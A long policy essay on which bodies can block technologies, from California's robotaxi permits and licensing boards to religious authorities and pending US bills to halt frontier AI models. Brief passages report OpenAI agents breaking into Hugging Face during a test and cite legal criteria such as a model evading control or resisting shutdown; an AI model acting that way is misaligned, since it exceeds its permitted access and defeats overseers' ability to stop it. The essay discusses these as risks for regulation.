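California splits its veto over driverless cars between two state agencies, and San Francisco's own government has none. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car is safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The governor appoints the head of the DMV and all five utilities commissioners, and none of these positions requires knowledge of robotics.

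In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had complained that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. One of the commissioners who voted in favor had been a lawyer for Cruise. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

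On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, saying Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had failed to mention what it contained.

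Cruise needed permits from both the California DMV and the state's Public Utilities Commission to offer driverless rides, so the DMV's decision was enough to end them whatever the commission thought. The two vetoes were less independent than they seemed, because both agencies relied on Cruise for much of their information. The DMV learned from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

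Determining whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers would take a comparison over millions of miles, so one accident is little evidence either way. The DMV had a stronger basis for judging whether Cruise had been candid. Officials who cannot evaluate a car's software can still compare what a company told them with the full recording, and a company that leaves out the worst part of an accident makes its other safety claims less credible. The suspension had no set length, but the DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for applying to have its permits back. Cruise never regained them, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

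California still requires permits from both the DMV and the commission. Waymo holds both and runs a paid driverless service in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo's cars may drive, but the company needs the commission's approval before it can carry passengers in the new areas. Since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices give the DMV evidence that does not come from the companies it licenses.

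### Professions that license themselves

Licensing rules written for people can also block AI. A state that bans practising law, medicine or therapy without a licence in effect bans software from doing the same work, because software cannot get a licence. Illinois made this explicit for therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, to help with records. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

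Medicine and law have similar barriers. Most states let only licensed clinicians prescribe drugs, though in January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI system advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. It dropped the plan after its chief executive said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

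Critics have long complained that professions use licensing rules to keep out cheaper competitors. The clearest evidence comes from North Carolina, where the state dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The dentists who had complained to the board were mostly worried about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has no immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

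*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) examined state limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. Strict limits raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent and had no detectable effect on infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. This result does not apply directly to chatbots, because nurse practitioners have years of clinical training.

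The evidence that professional self-interest drove the Illinois law is mixed. The state's association of social workers campaigned for it, and its members would lose work to cheap therapy chatbots. But legislators passed the law, not a board of therapists, and it stops therapists from profiting by offering clients their own chatbots. People also had reasons for concern unrelated to fees, including reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm.

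The Illinois law's design is harder to defend than its motives, because it gives a chatbot no way to qualify, however well it performs. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that people who used a therapy chatbot had larger reductions in symptoms of depression than people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial does not prove that such a product is safe on its own. But even a much better trial would make no difference under the law. The law also targets services that offer therapy, so it probably does not cover the general-purpose chatbots that many people already confide in. A company that builds a therapy product and tests it carefully may therefore face a stricter rule than a company whose general-purpose chatbot was never tested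 for that use.

The DoNotPay case suggests that such blocks are not always protectionist. The bar officials had an interest in stopping the company's "robot lawyer", but they may also have been right about it. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the company had advertised the product without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and ordered it to pay $193,000.

A board of therapists or lawyers is a lay body when it judges an AI system, but unlike most lay bodies, it has a stake in the decision. The HFEA's rule against a professional majority addresses this problem. A state that wants therapists' knowledge without giving them a veto could have them advise on the tests a chatbot must pass and leave the decision to people who do not compete with it.

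## Religious authorities

Most religious authorities have no statutory power over AI, such as a state's power to fine a company for offering AI therapy, but they can tell their members not to use a technology. Where the constitution gives clerics a role in government, they can advise or overrule legislators. Elsewhere they can try to persuade legislators and companies. There is no documented case of a religious body blocking an AI system for anyone outside its membership.

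### Kosher phones

Israel's Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) rabbis at first banned the internet. When community members began to need it for work, the rabbis allowed filtered access on home computers but rejected smartphones, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. They set up the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with the country's three main mobile networks to create a "kosher" phone that makes calls but cannot send messages, play video or go online.

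The committee certifies phones much as other rabbis certify food. A network that wants Haredi customers removes the features the committee objects to and applies for approval. Cellcom and Pelephone did this with basic Nokia and Telit handsets, according to Globes' *Cellcom, Pele-Phone to market “kosher” cellphones*. MIRS, the only network approved before them, had fallen out with the committee over the barriers in its phones. The companies gave up little by complying, since they could still sell ordinary phones to everyone else.

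Kosher lines have their own ranges of numbers because members could easily ignore the scheme if nobody knew which phone they had. A Haredi school that asks for parents' numbers can see which parents have an unapproved phone, and may turn away their children. Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann, in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, describe this as a system of surveillance in which leaders track numbers to identify disobedient members.

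The committee has also resisted rival certifiers. When Rami Levy, a supermarket chain, sold a kosher phone without the committee's approval, a spokesman told The Forward that approval had to come from the committee, "not a rabbi from the fringes". Yoaz Hendel, then communications minister, set out to break what he saw as a monopoly, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* explains that his reform would have let adults keep a kosher number when they switched to a smartphone, so the number would no longer have shown that its owner used a kosher phone. *Haredi Society and the Internet* (Black, 2022) adds that the reform would have made the committee's decisions more transparent.

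A leading rabbi responded by founding a second committee, which consulted lawyers and mobile technology experts, according to ch10.co.il's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body to the 'Rabbinical Committee'*. They advised on how to protect the scheme from the reform, not on whether smartphones are harmful. Israel's High Court then suspended the reform. *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, published by JPPI, a think tank that supported the reform, predicted that the suspension would probably end it permanently.

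### Rabbinical rulings on chatbots

After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the Skver Hasidim (a Haredi community that follows a dynasty of rabbis) banned AI and called it a "window into heresy", according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026).

In February 2026 senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade their followers to hold any "dialogue" with an AI system, even for work or with a company's automated customer service. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that they still allow tools that only produce something, such as an image, under the supervision of the group's centre. Their main reason was that many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to shallow conversation with it. NEWSru.co.il's *Раввины Гурского хасидизма запретили использовать искусственный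 интеллект* attributes the rules to the dynasty's technology committee. It is not clear whether the committee consulted anyone outside the community.

The Gur rule permits a powerful image generator and forbids a simple chatbot that tracks parcels. This distinction makes more sense as a response to how talking to a machine affects a person's character and faith, the question the rabbis claim competence over, than as a defense against cyberattacks. But the rabbis also rely on testable factual claims. They think the information from AI is often very poor, an objection that weakens as models improve. Their concern about addiction may become more justified, because better chatbots are more enjoyable to talk to. The rabbis could revise the rule, as their predecessors did with the internet.

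Rabbis' ability to enforce restrictions on AI depends partly on whether they can block access to it. In January 2026, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, learned that people could reach AI services by ordinary phone call, so a phone without internet access no longer protected its user from AI. According to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*, a rabbis' committee in Israel can block such numbers, but nobody has that power in the United States. The Lakewood rabbis called a day of prayer and urged parents and young people not to use the services.

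Other rabbis see no need for a ban. Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost every day and objects only to treating it as an authority on Jewish law, according to Amar (2026) in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*. Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that the secular left shares the Haredi rabbis' fear that AI threatens the whole social fabric.

### Amish trials

The Gur rabbis imposed a ban with a few exceptions, whereas Amish districts in North America often let people try a device first. A district is a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 families with its own unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*. A member starts using a new device, with or without the bishop's permission, and the neighbours watch how it affects his family and his ties to the community. Members reconsider the rules before each twice-yearly communion and need to be close to unanimous. Anyone who insists on keeping a forbidden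 device faces excommunication and shunning.

The telephone is the classic example. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed phones at home in the early twentieth century. Around 1910, church leaders banned them from houses because calls spread gossip and replaced visits. Many districts later allowed several families to share a phone in an outdoor shed, where a farmer could call a doctor or a customer but the winter cold would discourage long chats.

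Districts need little technical advice for such decisions, because they want to know whether people still visit and depend on one another, and members can see that for themselves. Each district sets its own rules, so one that bans something can also see what happens in a neighbouring district that allows it, which is evidence few other bodies with a veto get about what they have blocked.

This method works for harms that appear fairly quickly, stay within the community and stop when people give up the device. A district could sensibly try out a chatbot for six months, but such a trial could not show whether a model would help a stranger start an epidemic.

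### Clerics with constitutional powers

Iran gives clerics a veto over legislation. The Guardian Council has six clerics, whom the Supreme Leader appoints, and six lawyers, whom parliament elects from a list supplied by the head of the judiciary. Parliament must send the council every bill it passes. All 12 members vote on whether the bill complies with the constitution, but only the clerics vote on whether it complies with Islam, so four of them can block a bill even if all 290 members of parliament supported it.

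Iran's Guardian Council has ten days to object to a bill and can ask for ten more. If it does nothing, the bill can take effect. Parliament can amend a rejected bill, or a separate body, the Expediency Council, can settle the dispute in parliament's favour. The constitution does not require the Guardian Council to consult engineers about technology bills. The council rules on laws, not products, so it could not order a company to withdraw a chatbot. But if parliament voted to lift a ban on chatbots, the council could keep the ban in force by rejecting the bill.

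Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology advises legislators on whether laws conform to Islam, but they may ignore its advice. In November 2024 it considered virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic and route it through another server, often to get round government blocks. According to Dawn, the council called it un-Islamic to use VPNs to reach "immoral" content and asked the government to block technologies that affect social values. On the same day, the interior ministry asked the telecoms regulator to block unregistered VPNs, which it said terrorists were using.

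The council's chairman, Raghib Naeemi, argued that Islamic law lets a government prevent the "spread of evil", according to the Associated Press's *Pakistan's top cleric says use of VPNs is against Islamic laws* (2024). This religious argument also depended on a factual claim, that VPNs mainly serve immoral ends, and the news reports mention no technical advice on it. Many Pakistanis were using VPNs to reach the social network X, which the government had blocked since February. Critics quoted in The Media Line's *Pakistan Declares VPNs Against Islam, Critics Slam Digital Rights Crackdown* thought the ruling had less to do with religion than with suppressing protest.

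Naeemi withdrew the ruling after five days, telling reporters that nobody had declared VPNs un-Islamic and that a typist had left out the word "not", according to The Express Tribune's *CII chief rescinds VPN edict as 'clerical error'* (2024). He denied that the establishment had pressured him into issuing the original. In Nukta's *Saved by a typo*, he said the council objected to the misuse of content, not to VPNs, which it wanted people to register.

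Legal advice ended the government's plan to ban VPNs. Pakistan's law ministry advised that the country's cybercrime statute allows officials to block content but not tools, as Tom's Guide's *Pakistan U-turns on VPN ban* reports. The regulator then dropped the ban, which it had planned to begin after 30 November, according to TechRadar's *Pakistan withdraws plans for VPN ban*. The council's opinion may have given the government some religious justification for a few days, but it could not give officials the legal power to block VPNs.

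In April 2026 the Islamabad High Court defined the council's role more narrowly when it voided an opinion the council had given against a named individual in a cybercrime case. Daily Pakistan's *IHC strikes down CII opinion against Engineer Muhammad Ali Mirza* reports that the court called the council neither a fact-finding nor a judicial body, and held that it may advise only the legislatures, the president and the provincial governors. By that reasoning, the council could not declare a chatbot's answers criminal, though it could advise parliament to ban the chatbot.

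After a television channel broadcast sketches of sacred figures in 2026, the council advised that removing forbidden images after publication is no longer enough in the age of AI, according to Roznama Dunya's *اسلام آباد ہائیکورٹ کا ازدواجی اثاثوں سے متعلق فیصلہ شریعت سے متصادم* (2026). It asked for checks before publication, which would replace stop orders with something close to prior approval.

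### What the Vatican asks about AI

The Catholic Church has no veto over AI in most countries and relies on persuasion. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which two of its departments wrote and Pope Francis approved, makes its most definite request about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. It repeats Francis's call to reconsider their development and prohibit their use. It also asks for regulators to watch for excessive surveillance, and for laws that hold organisations accountable for what they do with AI. It does not claim a veto for the Church, and calls on families, companies, governments and international bodies to act at their own levels.

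Pope Leo XIV gave the subject more weight by devoting his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to it. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains that an encyclical is a papal letter with greater teaching authority than a departmental note. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from military and commercial competition rather than give it up. His more practical requests include independent audits, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal, according to *Leo's First Encyclical* on the site Where Peter Is. He declined to take a position for or against the technology as a whole.

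Leo said he had listened to scientists and engineers as well as officials, parents and teachers, according to RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch and said that AI companies face incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. His presence is some evidence that the industry is listening, but Anthropic also benefits from being seen with the pope. Leo has set up a commission to coordinate the Church's work on AI, so its requests may change as the technology does.

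In 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles promoted by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, but signing gave the academy no power to inspect or stop a product. There is also no sign that the Catholic theologians' brief supporting Anthropic changed Judge Lin's ruling.

### Italy's Law 40

Catholic teaching has accompanied binding limits on another technology. In *Donum Vitae* (1987), the Vatican taught that people must treat a human embryo as a person from conception, and it therefore rejected research that destroys embryos. It also rejected in vitro fertilisation. The Church claims authority to judge the embryo's moral status, and it can consult doctors and biologists through the Pontifical Academy for Life.

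Italy's Law 40 of 2004 departed from Catholic teaching by allowing IVF, but its restrictions were among the strictest in Europe. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer them all at once. The law banned donated eggs and sperm, research that harmed embryos and, with narrow exceptions, freezing embryos.

Opponents of Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction forced a referendum in 2005, which would be valid only if more than half the electorate voted. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the Italian bishops' conference, urged people to stay at home, and only about a quarter voted. The bishops may not have saved the law, though, because turnout was about the same in a 2003 referendum on employment law and power lines.

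The Church did not change its teaching, but judges removed much of the law:

- In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the rule on transferring them together, because they stopped doctors from adapting treatment to the patient and exposed women to avoidable risks.
- In 2014 it struck down the ban on donated eggs and sperm.
- In 2015 it let fertile couples with serious inherited diseases use IVF and have their embryos tested. Italian law already allowed a woman to abort a fetus with such a disease, so the ban was hard to defend as consistent.

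The European Court of Human Rights upheld the research ban in 2015, when a woman who wanted to donate her stored embryos to science challenged it. In 2016 the Constitutional Court left the matter to parliament, and the ban remained in force. The three-embryo limit was vulnerable partly because it imposed one medical rule on patients with different needs. Clinical evidence could not refute the research ban in the same way, because the ban depends on a moral judgment about what an embryo is owed.

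### Value questions and people outside the faith

The best case for listening to religious bodies is that they can offer guidance on moral questions that safety tests can't answer. A test can measure whether a chatbot helps someone write malicious code, but not whether it is good for a lonely teenager to have a machine as her closest friend. Religious thinkers have argued about friendship, work and killing for centuries, and members of their faiths accept their guidance on these subjects. Religious bodies may also notice people whom a risk assessment leaves out. Leo's encyclical, for example, discusses the poorly paid workers who label data and the children who mine materials for AI hardware.

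One way to check whether an authority is staying within its competence is to ask what evidence would change its mind. Francis held that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He would presumably have held this even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so it is a judgement of value. But *Antiqua et Nova* also ranks deliberate misuse of AI as a more immediate concern than the theoretical risks. This ranking is partly a forecast, which theologians have no special skill at making.

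The main objection is that a religious veto with the force of law binds people who do not share the faith. Italy's Law 40 applied to atheists, Muslims and Protestants as well as to Catholics. Some patients avoided it by going abroad for treatment, but those without the money or time to travel could not. *Cross Border Reproductive Care in Six European Countries* (Shenfield et al., 2010) found that nearly a third of the foreign patients surveyed at fertility clinics came from Italy, and most of the Italians gave legal restrictions as a reason.

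The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should support laws on fundamental matters only for reasons that people of other faiths, or none, could reasonably accept. He later allowed them to use religious arguments too, provided they eventually added reasons that others could reasonably accept. Critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff reply that this is unfair to believers, because secular views of a good life are just as disputed. A defender of Law 40 could add that if an embryo is a person, the law protects a third party and does not merely enforce a private morality. That argument depends on the embryo's status, which is the point in dispute.

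Most of the Vatican's requests about AI, such as independent audits, easily pass Rawls's test because people can support them without being religious. A legal ban on conversation with chatbots would fail the test if it were based on the Gur rabbis' spiritual reasons, though no one appears to have proposed such a ban.

The objection also has some force within a religious community. The Amish baptise people as adults, so members have at least formally agreed to the rules before they can be shunned for breaking them, whereas a Haredi child whose place at school depends on her parents' phone number has not agreed to any rules. JPPI argued that Hendel's reform would have given hundreds of thousands of ultra-Orthodox Israelis a choice of phone service that other citizens already had.

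## Licences, stop orders and pauses compared

No federal statute expressly lets an American official stop a frontier model because it is dangerous, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law in June 2026. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that would create such a power. The bills differ on who would hold it, what would trigger it, and whether a model could go ahead while officials were deciding.

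None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and all lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

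Five of the six designs in the table are proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) and LawAI's plan for Congress to approve major government uses of AI would make a project wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and a draft by Anthropic would let a project proceed until somebody ordered it to stop. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, also works by stop order. A dash marks a point that the published summaries leave open.

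| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | LawAI's proposal | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Advanced development stops | Government may not use the system | Model proceeds | Model proceeds | Model proceeds | Model proceeds |
| Trigger | The model counts as "advanced" | Use in a sensitive area | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a listed violation | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
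| Decider | Secretary of a new department | Congress | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security Department | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Technical input | Board of AI experts | New congressional office of technologists | Licensed verifiers; an under secretary | Commerce and intelligence officials | Independent evaluator | The EU's AI Office; a scientific panel |
| Burden of proof | Developer | Executive branch | Secretary, at a hearing | — | Commerce Department | Commission |
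| Duration | Pause until the regulator has rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | Until Congress approves | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | — | Set by the judge | No fixed limit |
| Review | — | Another vote | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | — | Appeal | EU courts |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | — | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | — | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

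### Licences

Licensing had influential supporters in 2023. That May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to shut out smaller rivals. Congress enacted none of these ideas, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

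Hawley's later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would require less. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, so the bill would secure independent measurement without giving anyone a full veto. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee in September 2025.

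The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced development until a new cabinet-level regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that this regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define "advanced", could move the threshold as the technology changed, and would have complete access to developers' data centers and digital systems.

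The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured computers, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If any one of these criteria were enough, the ban would probably cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The secretary would then have to supervise the destruction of commercial products, which is a very different task from preventing a hypothetical future system.

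The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, those models would escape the law unless Congress changed it, so false approvals become more likely as methods improve. A secretary of artificial intelligence with an open definition could lower the threshold in weeks, but could also stretch the definition to cover almost anything. That makes false blocks more likely whenever the secretary is overcautious or under political pressure.

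In LawAI's proposal the applicant would be the government itself, and a distracted or gridlocked Congress would block an agency's use of AI by doing nothing. That default is easier to defend for domestic surveillance than for a tool that repairs government computers during an attack. Congress would also have to comply with *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote. An approval with legal force has to pass both chambers and go to the president. He would presumably sign an approval his own officials had requested, so in practice the House and the Senate would each hold a veto.

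### Constitutional limits on licensing

A developer denied a licence would probably argue that the denial violated its freedom of speech. American courts presume that a *prior restraint*, an order forbidding expression in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and set conditions for any similar scheme. The censor must act quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.

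It is unclear whether those conditions apply to AI models. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. The argument about exchanging ideas is weaker for a model's weights, because people seldom read them to learn an idea. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but applied a more lenient test because the law restricted what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

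A licence is therefore probably safest when it applies to a training run, which looks like industrial activity, and most vulnerable when it applies to publishing weights or research. The reason for a refusal also matters, because blocking a model for breaking into computers restricts conduct, while blocking it for explaining how to make a pathogen restricts information. Even a restriction on information might survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist organisations training and expert advice, and deferred heavily to the government's view of the danger.

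Congress must also give a regulator some standard to apply. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that an "intelligible principle" is enough. That test is lenient, but a law giving a secretary total authority to define "advanced" AI might fail it. A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to tell what it forbids, so a 20-year sentence for building something that matches "human cognitive performance" is open to challenge as too vague. A limit expressed in computation avoids this problem because an engineer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed it.

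Constitutional law favours emergency stop orders with quick review over open-ended licences, though nobody has tested either on a frontier model. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The law is less favourable to keeping the decision away from the president. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 against laws that protect agency officials from removal.

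### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

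The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

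1. Warning. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a warning, and need not act on one.

2. Provisional order. The secretary can stop the model on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

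3. Hearing. The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

4. Final order. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most, or 7 days after the decision on a hearing if that comes sooner. To continue the block, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and reasons. If the secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must include an assessment that uses them.

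5. Expiry or renewal. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, the secretary must answer within 14 days.

6. Court review. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

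A developer that waited until day 10 to request a hearing might get its decision on day 40, which would leave the secretary five days to issue a final order. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These deadlines make delay a problem for the official, whereas a licensing system makes it a problem for the applicant.

These protections are weaker than they appear. The secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the official who issued the order also controls the first review of it. In court, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, which must show that the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies on contested forecasts, as they did over nuclear waste. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except to hear a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority,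 violates the Constitution. This exception may not cover a developer's claim that a particular order violated its freedom of speech.

The requirement that the risk be "imminent" is also weaker than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself doesn't have to be imminent. A model that has a one in 1,000 chance of helping somebody kill 60 people next year arguably presents that risk today. An order would then depend on whether a one in 1,000 chance is "material", which the bill doesn't define, so two officials who agree on the estimate could still disagree about whether to issue one.

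The verifiers would instead have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is close to the blocking threshold described earlier. The secretary's finding need not mention benefits, so a secretary could lawfully block a model that the verifier thought was worth the risk.

Verifiers would have reason to be cautious. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, but not if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. There is no comparable penalty for a false alarm, although a verifier that raised many might lose customers. This asymmetry suits a warning system if the person receiving the warnings knows about it.

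The secretary would be a politician. The bill requires the secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security but expressly denies the under secretary a veto. The secretary must send Congress each emergency order within three days. The public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order could stay confidential for as long as it lasted.

Another clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. An official who instead cited espionage or unreliable supply could still try to use another statute.

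Trahan has since been revising the bill. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. The ban also covers requirements that a developer get outside approval before releasing a model, so it would probably prevent a state from licensing frontier models for catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the new version and that it also adds disclosure and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems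 help build their successors with little human involvement.

The change affects how many bodies hold a veto. If stricter state laws survive, the California or New York legislature could add its own licence on top of the federal stop order, and a developer would have to satisfy every state in which it wanted to operate.

### Other stop orders

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Department. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical means to stop their models. The second duty is useful whichever official orders a shutdown, since a developer without those means could not comply.

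The bill also allows gradual responses. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists reducing a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending its operation and shutting it down completely. A lay official who doubts a risk estimate can use the milder measures while testers check it, so a mistaken block does less harm.

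Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would more easily apply to such a case, provided the possible harm was large enough.

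Congress could not simply pass both bills as they stand, because under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, no other law authorises a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it refers expressly to the FRONTIER Act's procedure. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate frameworks by Maria Cantwell and Mark Warner focus on incident reports and testing.

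Anthropic's draft is the closest of the designs to *Freedman* because the Commerce Department has to go to court and prove its case to a federal judge, who decides whether to issue the order. The draft also separates the body that seeks a block from the one that imposes it, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do until there is a final order. This process is slower, and a judge who has never seen a safety evaluation would have to read one under pressure.

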